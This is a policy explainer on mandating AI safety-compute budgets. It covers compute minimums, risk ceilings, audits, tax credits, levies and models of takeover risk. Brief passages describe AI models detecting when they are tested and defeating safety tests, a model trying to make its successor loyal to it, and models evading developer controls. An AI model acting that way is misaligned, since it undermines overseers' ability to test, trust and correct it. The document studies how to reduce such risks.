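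The larger worry, which a reader raised in a reply on the AI Futures Project's site, is that slowing American research would let China overtake the United States. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American discoveries and from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Toner agrees that distillation helps Chinese companies but warns against assuming that their advances rest solely on theft. If their own research matters more than the project thinks, the United States has less time. Publication would also shorten that time, since the one-year estimate depends on China no longer getting new American discoveries.

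Kokotajlo still thinks domestic rules should come first. He told a Lawfare podcast in August that he partly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happened until the United States and China reached a deal. He thinks China is more likely to agree to limits once the United States has adopted a good version of them.

### Most of the extra time comes early

The project's other main concession is that a constant share adds most of its time while AI ability is still relatively low. Suppose AI passes through three stages on its way to outperforming the best human experts, and progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. At full speed, the stages last ten, six and two months. A compute rule that doubles the length of each stage would add 18 months in total, but ten of them would fall in the first stage and only two in the last.

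Extra time would be most valuable in the last stage, when the models are more dangerous and better able to help with safety research. Partly for this reason, the project would prefer a direct limit on risk if regulators could run one well.

Extra time at lower levels of ability also has some value, because if companies cannot yet protect their models, thieves have less to steal while security improves. A fixed share of compute is also harder for a government to abuse than a judgement about risk, for example to punish a company for political reasons, because it applies equally to every frontier developer and a breach is easier to prove.

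One way to shift the extra time is to restrict which models do the research. Instead of the customer minimum, the project suggests letting developers do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the compute minimums, it expects this rule to make progress faster at low levels of ability and slower at high ones. Lawmakers could combine the rule with a transparent safety minimum.

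The safety share could also rise as models improve. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes that developers commit a quarter of their compute to safety when a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and a larger share after that. The post puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25 percent figure comes from a loose analogy with nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The author admits that the commitment would be too small, since AI would outperform top experts at about 210 according to the AI Futures Project's model. But a commitment that starts at a known score avoids an argument over how much to slow AI today.

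### Getting auditors through the door

Auditors have to account for all of a developer's chips, even if they never judge the purpose of published research. Otherwise, a company could publish everything it did on 25 percent of its declared compute and run secret experiments on undeclared chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore proposes a first step that nearly every plan to slow AI would need. Developers would regularly report how much compute they used for AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports.

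Larsen and Dean combine those reports with a cap on capability research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI progress by about a year, which they think would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control. Auditors enforcing such a cap have to decide which research counts as capability research, so the cap depends more on their judgement than the publication rule does.

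Access is a weak point in all of these plans. The AI Futures Project's example of employee-level access is what Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A reader replied on the project's site that this access is voluntary, and that a company could withdraw it once an audit threatened to restrict its training. Another reader compared it with banking, where the law gives examiners access that a bank cannot really refuse. Enforcing a compute minimum would require similar powers.

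According to the project, the US government could require pacing today with little preparation, though some measures may need Congress. Another reader disputes the first claim, arguing that no existing statute mentions how companies divide their compute and that the Defense Production Act, one of the more likely candidates, exists to make factories produce more of something. The same reader estimates that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Someone else answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

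The November 2026 elections have made legislation more likely but not easy. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes both pacing and binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The project suggests that states or agreements between companies could enforce some of its proposals, but the FRONTIER Act, if passed, might stop states from enforcing this one. Companies could run the 5 to 20 percent pilot voluntarily, though they could stop whenever publishing became too expensive.

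## The case for risk limits, tax credits or no mandate

A developer could spend any required minimum share of its budget on safety and still release a dangerous model, while another might build a safe model with a small safety budget because its researchers were good or its methods cautious. Some people who worry about AI as much as Bengio and Hinton do would therefore limit the risk a model may pose instead of setting a spending minimum. Others would use tax credits to make safety research cheaper without requiring it, and many opponents of AI regulation would let companies set their own safety budgets.

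### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project regards its compute minimums as an imperfect substitute for limiting the chance of catastrophe directly. Once regulators were ready, it would prefer a ceiling on the risk each developer may create. Its example is "less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

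Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. They would have to predict the risk, because measuring it after an irreversible disaster would be too late. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Suppose three assessors put a developer's risk for the next month at 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.2 percent and the developer is over the limit. If the most pessimistic assessor gets a fifth of the weight and the other two get two-fifths each, the average is 0.96 percent and the developer complies.

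The 1 percent figure comes from a rough calculation about the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task. As an example, the project assumes that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that a ceiling could cut that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run an independent risk of 1 percent a month for 18 months, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99^54, or 58 percent, which leaves a total risk of 42 percent, close to the target.

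But a ceiling would probably slow the companies down, and every extra month adds some risk. The table shows what happens if the period lasts 30 months, which uses up the extra year the project thinks the United States could spare.

| Each company's monthly risk | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (roughly full speed) | 75% | 90% |
| 1% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.57% | 27% | 40% |

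To keep total risk at 40 percent over 30 months, each company would have to average about 0.57 percent a month. The project would allow more than that in the most dangerous months, since it expects the early months to be less risky.

Even a 1 percent ceiling permits a very high risk. The project points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, the 1 percent ceiling allows nearly 14,000 times that hourly risk, and the accident would be much worse.

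A risk ceiling would deal with underspending by making a developer pay for whatever brings its estimated risk down. If staff caught a model trying to make the next model loyal to it instead of to people, a spending floor would let the company keep using the model as long as its safety budget was large enough. Under a ceiling, the company would probably have to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem, which could cost a lot of revenue without increasing spending on safety research. A ceiling would also let a company move faster when it had a strong safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

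Research that takes years would benefit less from a risk limit. Work that might produce results in 2029 does not change an assessor's estimate of next month's risk, so a developer near the limit might cut that work to pay for better monitoring. The project admits that a risk limit may not encourage enough long-term research. This is a reason to have a spending floor as well.

It would also be hard to find assessors whose numbers deserve this much weight. METR has already assessed the risks at several developers, but its report includes no numerical estimate. Companies would press assessors to give low figures. The project warns that a badly run ceiling could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

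### Testing with the power to block a release

A government could also control outcomes by testing models and stopping the dangerous ones. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes rules but no minimum safety budget for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

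Anthropic's framework says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but it lists the powers to do so only as possible approaches. For example, an agency could forbid a company to release further models until it had corrected a violation, such as hiring an unqualified evaluator. The framework is more tentative than Quartz's report, which said Anthropic was asking Congress for legal authority to block dangerous models.

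In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, under the bill the government could block a model only if the threat was foreseeable, imminent and serious enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

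Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted, the harm from leaving the model in use.

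Evaluators would also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, although he also called the proposal "pretty reasonable". In its June framework, Anthropic had warned about such "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

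Developers have less financial reason to spend on safety when it is harder for the government to block a release. Suppose a blocked release would cost a developer $500 million, and $100 million of safety work would cut the chance of a block from 40 percent to 10 percent. The work would save the company $150 million on average, so it would be worth doing even for a company that cares only about profit. If the legal test were so demanding that the government succeeded in only a tenth of those cases, the same work would cut the chance of a block from 4 percent to 1 percent. It would then save only $15 million, far less than it costs, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

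A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put more of the burden on developers than Anthropic's draft does. It would bar them from releasing a model unless they took part in federal testing, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The Energy Department would run the tests and could demand a model's code, training data and weights. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer that refused to take part could still release its model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

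### When outcome rules fail

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied outcome rules, also called performance-based regulation, for more than two decades. His main warning, in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), is that such rules work only as well as regulators can monitor outcomes. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AI models that detect when they are being tested could defeat a safety test in much the same way, even if nobody at the company intended it.

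Honest companies can also pass a test and miss its purpose. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of airbags. American regulators first tested them with dummies the size of an average man, and carmakers built airbags that passed but put children and smaller adults at greater risk. Similarly, AI developers might neglect any danger that their assessors had not thought to test for.

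Rare disasters are especially hard to regulate by outcome. Inspectors can measure a factory's emissions continuously, but they have to predict the chance of a nuclear meltdown, according to *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), which reports from a workshop with officials from a dozen agencies. A developer that runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without one, and a developer that runs a tenth of that risk has a 99 percent chance. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing about which developer was safer from a year without a catastrophe. A National Academies presentation describes the same problem in other high-hazard industries, where regulators struggle to tell whether their rules reduce rare accidents.

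Companies also lose some of the freedom that makes outcome rules attractive when compliance depends on prediction. Participants at the 2002 workshop noted that a safety standard for nuclear plants may force companies to follow a detailed modelling method, especially if regulators must approve each simulation. Under a risk ceiling for AI, someone would similarly have to decide which evidence counts and how assessors should turn it into a percentage.

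In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that either performance standards or liability for harm would work well for general-purpose models, because people use them in so many ways that monitoring and enforcement become very difficult. They would instead require each company to run a risk-management system. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a cycle in which a company identifies the ways its model could cause harm, acts against them, checks the results and revises its plan, perhaps with outside auditors watching.

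Rules that require companies to plan for safety have worked in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found that toxic air pollution was lower in states that made factories plan to prevent it, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans. Researchers could judge those plans by measuring pollution and counting illnesses, but they can't count the AI catastrophes that a plan prevented. The evidence therefore better supports requiring plans for frequent harms, such as fraud committed with AI tools, than for the disasters that lead people to propose a spending floor.

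### A duty to provide enough

A rule can require adequate resources without naming an amount, as the EU's code of practice does. Companies that sign the code commit to giving the people who manage severe risks resources appropriate to those risks, including staff, money and computing power. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, gives "Allocation of appropriate resources" its own heading, next to a section on who is responsible for each risk.

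In its guidance on corporate compliance programmes, the US Justice Department asks prosecutors to consider whether a company's compliance staff have resources and technology comparable to those it uses to pursue business. Their assessment can affect whether they charge the company and how severely they treat it. The guidance sets no required ratio, but the comparison is similar to that in the one-third proposal, which measures safety spending against commercial effort.

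A duty of this kind can adjust to the danger. A developer whose model could help design a virus would need more safety staff than one whose model only translates documents, and both would need more after a serious incident. An inspector could also notice problems that don't show up in a spending percentage, such as a developer that meets a 5 percent floor while its safety researchers wait weeks for chips that capability researchers get the same day.

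The weakness is that "appropriate" is a matter of opinion. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead illustrate the problem with vegetation beside a railway. A rule can require that it not become a fire hazard, or that it be kept at least three feet from the track. The first covers more dangers, but the second is much easier to enforce. A regulator who thinks the hypothetical developer's $600 million of safety spending is inadequate would have to argue about what "adequate" means with a company that knows far more about its own models.

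Prosecutors usually judge a company's compliance budget after something has gone wrong, when a thin budget is easier to criticise. An AI regulator would have to judge a frontier developer's safety spending beforehand to catch underspending in time, and could use a numerical share as a warning sign. A developer below 5 percent would not automatically break the law, but it would have to explain why its resources were enough.

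### Paying developers to do more

Governments could also pay for part of the research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions where necessary) and maintain a published policy for managing risk as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

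The proposal does not make clear what the 25 percent applies to. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $40 million of qualifying spending. He takes 25 percent of the whole amount, not just the increase, and gets $10 million, but he calls this the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. A $10 million credit cuts a tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21 percent federal corporate tax saves only $2.1 million.

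These differences become large for a frontier developer. Suppose the hypothetical developer raises its safety spending from $600 million to $700 million, all of which qualifies.

| What the 25 percent means | Calculation | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| A credit on all safety spending | 25% of $700 million | $175 million |
| A credit on the increase alone | 25% of $100 million | $25 million |
| Tax-free income equal to a quarter of safety spending | 21% of $175 million | $37 million |

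A credit on all spending, given only to developers that increase it, would be generous but poorly targeted. A developer that kept its spending at $600 million would get nothing, while one that raised it to $601 million would get just over $150 million, or about $150 for each extra dollar of research. A developer could also alternate between $500 million and $700 million and collect $175 million every second year without raising its average spending. A credit on only the increase would cost much less, but it would still reward some bunching of spending into alternate years. Comparing each year with an average of several earlier years would make alternating less profitable.

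Haykel argues that a credit would help align companies' interests with the public's, because safety research benefits people who do not pay for it. That is true, but 25 percent may be too little. In the earlier example of a $200 billion accident, a developer had to spend $500 million on research that would save the company only $200 million. A 25 percent credit on the full cost would reduce that spending to $375 million, and the credit would have to exceed 60 percent before a company that cared only about profit would fund the research. A 25 percent credit would instead encourage research that was already nearly profitable, such as a $100 million project that would bring the company $80 million in benefits.

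A tax credit has some practical advantages over a spending floor. It is voluntary and needs no penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its proposal for a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. A spending floor would probably not qualify, because reconciliation is meant for taxes and government spending. But unprofitable developers owe no tax on profits, so the credit would do little for them unless they could sell it or receive it as cash, as Haykel suggests.

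The government would still have to define safety. The eight qualifying areas include data privacy and "Human-AI Collaboration", so a company could claim the credit for making its chatbot easier to use. Relabelling other work as qualifying research is a familiar problem under research tax rules. Publication would help outsiders notice it, as with transparent safety compute, but a company could still claim the credit for an honestly reported study of its chatbot's interface.

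### A levy for outside research

A levy would take the choice of research away from the developer. If the government charged 2 percent of compute spending, the hypothetical developer would pay $200 million a year into a fund for universities and nonprofits. Accountants would have to measure its compute spending, but nobody would have to decide which of its projects counted as safety. The fund's managers would decide which outside research qualified, and unlike the developer, they would have no product to sell.

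Legislators could also charge the levy when companies buy chips. Few companies sell advanced chips, so the levy would be simpler to collect. However, it would raise costs for hospitals and universities that buy the same chips, and it would miss chips that developers already own. A levy on compute use would target frontier developers more precisely, but it would require audited records that they do not yet keep.

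Outside researchers funded by a levy could study questions a company would rather avoid, and they would not lose their funding if its sales fell. But, as with donated compute, they would still need access to the company's unreleased models. A levy might also leave the company's own safety team no larger than before, or give executives an excuse to shrink it. A levy therefore suits independent testing and basic research better than the daily work of making a particular model safe.

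The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the ways to influence how developers use compute, but recommends percentage minimums instead. Anthropic's June framework makes a more limited suggestion, that companies pay into a common fund for independent evaluators. An evaluator paid from that fund would have less reason to please the developer it evaluates.

### Leaving budgets to the companies

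Opponents of mandates do not think government should decide how much safety is enough. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as saying he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". They can argue that developers know their models best and can change their methods in days, while a law may take years to amend. Companies also have their own reasons to avoid accidents, since they could lose customers, staff and investors after a serious one. Brookings replies that social media companies asked for the same freedom, and that the results included invasions of privacy and the spread of misinformation.

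Much of the industry's economic argument concerns conflicting state laws. The International Center for Law & Economics worries that one restrictive state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group CCIA, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions. The argument supports one national rulebook but has little bearing on whether that rulebook should include a spending floor.

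Another objection is that regulation protects large companies from smaller ones. A $20 million audit takes 0.2 percent of the hypothetical developer's compute budget, but 10 percent of a challenger's $200 million budget. The spending floor is less of a problem, because it is a percentage, so a smaller company would owe less, and a law can exempt small developers altogether. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and suggests that rules could apply to companies above a certain level of research or compute spending. A challenger just above that level would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to pay for audits and safety research while trying to catch up with much richer rivals.

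Much of the political resistance comes from fear of losing to China. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", CNA reports, and in March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". How much a floor would slow American companies depends on its size. A floor of 5 percent of compute would take $100 million, or less than 2 percent, of the $5.6 billion of compute that the hypothetical developer uses for capability and other research. A floor of one third of the research budget would take about $2.1 billion, or 28 percent, of the $7.4 billion it spends on other research. The objection is weak against a low floor but serious against the one-third share, unless other countries adopt something similar.

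Some opponents also say that the harm is unproven. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed by leading developers has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This is a fair reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster, including the AI Futures Project's 75 percent. But it does not show that the risk is small, because a short record without catastrophes would be likely even if the risk were high. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that experts disagree about the size of the risks, and conclude that regulation should, for now, mainly help policymakers find out how large they are. That supports requiring disclosure and testing before requiring a safety budget.

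Without a mandate, the government could still intervene. In June, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although Congress had passed no federal AI law. Hashim thinks such treatment explains why Anthropic tries so hard in its draft bill to restrict the government's power to block a model. A company that fears arbitrary orders might even prefer a fixed spending rule, because it would at least know in advance what it had to do.

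Congress has shown little support for removing state rules without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. On November 19, 2026, Representative Trahan released an outline of changes to the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. If Congress passed the act with those changes, a state could probably require a safety-spending floor and the published accounts and audits needed to enforce it.

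## Whether more safety compute lowers risk, and who gives it up

A safety-spending floor is worth having only if more safety research makes AI less dangerous. It also takes chips from either customers or capability researchers. Gan models both problems in one set of equations. In his main scenario, tripling the share of compute that goes to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 58 percent, and doing most of the extra safety work early cuts it to about 51 percent. Nobody has measured how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works, so these results depend on guesses about both.

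### Gan's equations

Gan follows one developer through the period in the AI Futures Project's risk-ceiling example, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. He calls it the takeoff period, and it lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer's total compute doubles every six months, and it uses 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The three shares always add up to the whole:

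*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Here *x* is the share for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for customers. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

monthly rise in *F* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

*K* is the developer's total compute, and φ(*F*) is the research productivity of a model with capability *F*. φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the period. Research speed scales with the square root of the research share, so halving the share slows research by 29 percent instead of 50 percent. Halving the share delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because total compute keeps growing.

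Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*:

monthly rise in *S* = σ × [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)]

The constant σ, set at 0.086, is how much the developer learns each month at the normal 5 percent safety share. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff learn from watching models in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

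Knowledge then reduces the hazard, λ, which is the monthly chance of permanently losing control of AI:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × monthly rise in *F*] × e^(−*S*)

*h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of capability *F* for a month, during which it has repeated chances to do harm. *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. The last factor shrinks both dangers as knowledge, *S*, grows, so that adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger.

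Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

At full speed *H* is 1.39, which makes *P* 75 percent.

### What a larger safety share buys

Gan limits what a regulator may ask of customers. In his main scenario, they can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability can be delayed by more than 12 months. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, these limits allow a constant safety share of 14.8 percent. The developer then learns 36 percent faster. By month 18 it has reduced the danger to 12 percent of what it would have been with no safety knowledge, compared with 21 percent at the normal share.

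Larger budgets buy more safety, but with diminishing returns.

| Safety share | Customers' share | Value of services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | None | 75% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| 30.7% | 19.3% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
| 45.7% | 4.3% | 69.1% | 31.2% |

Half the compute goes to capability research in every row. The first ten points of extra safety compute cut the risk by 17 percentage points, while the last 15 cut it by about ten.

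The one-third share that Bengio and Hinton proposed applies to research and development, which takes 55 percent of compute in Gan's starting split, so it comes to 18.3 percent of all compute. Gan does not run this case, but if the extra safety compute comes from capability research, his equations give about a 47 percent chance of catastrophe and a takeoff period that ends less than two months later. Customers would lose more than the 11.5 percent budget allows, because better models would reach them later.

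Timing matters almost as much as the amount. Under the same budget, a developer could devote 25.8 percent of its compute to safety until *F* reaches 0.3, then return to 5 percent, which cuts the risk to 52.1 percent. A 12-stage schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and falls to the 5 percent minimum when *F* is 0.5 cuts the risk to 51.0 percent. Both schedules concentrate safety compute early, though at full speed *F* doesn't reach 0.3 until around month 12 or 0.5 until around month 15.

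Early safety work does more good because it reduces all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less from it, because a given share of compute is worth less to them when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. Both points count against plans that raise the safety share as models improve, such as ptd's proposal to start at a set test score. Such a plan fits Gan's result better if the share finishes rising before the takeoff period begins.

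The order could reverse if safety research became much more productive as models improved. Gan calculates that its productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month, and more than threefold over the period. That is possible, because researchers could then experiment on the dangerous models and use them in their work.

### The guesses behind the results

Gan takes the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example, along with its judgment that a cautious approach could cut the risk to 40 percent. He reads that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues, and sets σ to produce exactly that effect. The equations therefore show what follows if safety research works about as well as the project's staff think, but they cannot be evidence that it works.

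The safety share reduces risk less under a less optimistic guess about the pause. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50 percent, the 14.8 percent safety share leaves a 62.9 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 57.7 percent. Someone who thinks safety research is equally effective but puts the risk at full speed at 25 percent would expect the same share to cut it to 16.3 percent. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent, the share would cut it to 3.1 percent.

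If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and the underlying dangers stay the same, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9 percent. A safety share of 14.5 percent cuts it to 96.8 percent, which hardly justifies the effort. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, moving chips to it from capability research raises the risk, because the developer spends more months with dangerous models.

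Gan also assumes in his main scenario that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger instead continues afterward at full strength and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a 14.5 percent safety share leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. His paper is a single-author preprint. Gan, an economist, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output himself. Independent numerical methods reproduce his calculations but cannot test his assumptions.

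### Customers or capability research

Customers get less service now if the compute for safety comes from them, whereas taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models but gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. At the 14.8 percent safety share, moving one more percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days and reduces danger by 25 percent more than taking the same point from customers.

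The loss from that delay depends on what happens to the research chips after the takeoff period. If customers can use the chips at once, their share jumps to 95 percent when the period ends, so each day of delay is a large loss. If customers can't use them because the chips are better suited to training, their share stays at 45 percent and the loss is much smaller. The table compares the two cases for one more percentage point of safety compute.

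| Who gives up the compute | Services lost | Cut in total danger | Cut for each 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Capability research, if customers can use the freed chips | 2.1% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 1.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% |

If customers can use more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period, the compute for safety should come from them, because less is lost that way than by taking it from capability research. If they can use less than that, the reverse is true, and capability research should contribute too.

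The threshold moves a long way when Gan changes his assumptions.

| Change | Break-even customer share |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research speed depends less on compute (exponent 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
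| Extra service loses value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

A threshold above 95 percent means that capability research should give up as much compute as customers can use. The row on how quickly extra service loses value is the most worrying, because Gan chose the square root for his main scenario without estimating it. Short-run studies of what customers pay for AI output suggest that the value falls much faster, which would strongly favour taking the compute from capability research.

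Gan concludes that Anthropic should take additional safety compute from capability research. With the rest of his main scenario unchanged, capability research is the better source once it uses more than 64 percent of compute. He applies that test to the share of Anthropic's compute spending that did not serve paying customers, which was at least 73 percent. However, excluding free use and safety work lowers that minimum to about 62 percent, which still includes the company's internal use. Anthropic's capability research could therefore be above or below the 64 percent threshold.

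A law that only set a minimum for safety compute would let the company choose which other use of compute to cut. Gan infers that Anthropic already values an hour of research compute above the revenue it could earn by selling that hour. Such a company would probably meet the minimum by serving fewer customers. Adding a minimum for compute that serves customers, like the AI Futures Project's, would prevent this, so the safety compute would have to come from capability research.

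### When safety work also advances capability

A regulator would have to set a minimum safety share before knowing how well safety research works. Gan therefore tests fixed shares in 13 scenarios for how that research works. In some, safety research is more or less productive than in his main scenario, or its results partly stop working on stronger models. In three, safety research also advances capability, at the one-fifth spillover rate the AI Futures Project assumes.

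For each version, he compares the fixed share with the best share a regulator could choose if they knew which version was true. In the ten versions without spillover, the fixed share under the main budget leaves the chance of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best share would. With spillover, the gap reaches 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether there was spillover would eliminate that worst-case gap when customers can use the freed chips, but knowing whether safety research was weak would not reduce it.

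If safety work also produces better models (spillover), customers get them sooner and lose less, so an informed regulator could demand more safety research for the same loss to customers. The AI Futures Project gives an example split of 5 percent for capability research, 25 percent for safety and 70 percent for customers. Without spillover, Gan's equation for research speed implies that this split would delay the end of the takeoff period by about 15 months, which exceeds his 12-month limit. With spillover, the delay is about ten months, which is within the limit.

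Most of the 5.9-point gap is a missed chance to reduce risk. In these equations, spillover itself raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.6 points under the same fixed rule, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

The best affordable share is about the same whether safety research is 50 percent more productive or only a quarter as productive, so not knowing its productivity does little harm when choosing a share. But the remaining risk is 31 percent in the first case and 97 percent in the second, and a legislator deciding whether to have a floor at all needs to know which is closer to the truth.

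### How much society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of around $10 million that American government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American economic output per head. Jones counts only people alive today, so his argument does not depend on the value of future generations.

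If *m* is the share of national income that a country spends on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

*m* / (1 − *m*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the chance of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1 percent for *δ* and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side and the best share are both 1.8 percent.

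Jones's full calculation gives a much larger figure of 15.8 percent of national income every year, which would cut the risk over ten years from an assumed 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He assumes that half of the risk would remain however much is spent, and that spending an entire year's national income would eliminate half of the rest. When he varies the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of national income.

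In a third of those simulations, however, the best amount is zero. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. With Jones's main assumptions, for instance, making the spending five times less effective would make any of it a waste. His calculation, like Gan's, depends on how much a given amount of research improves safety, which is unknown.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly high figure. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid even a 1 percent risk. But they compare a risky future with a safe one, so their figure applies to removing the danger completely, which no available measure can do.

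Neither paper supports a particular minimum for developers' safety spending. One percent of American national income is roughly $290 billion a year, almost 500 times what the hypothetical developer spends on safety and more than 14 times its revenue. If Jones is even roughly right, most of the money would have to come from governments. He ends by asking whether they should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

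### Safety in a race

The developer in Gan's model has no rivals and no interests of its own, and race models add both. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains an early race model, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, safety precautions slow a developer down, and developers cut safety for the same reason as in the earlier payoff table.

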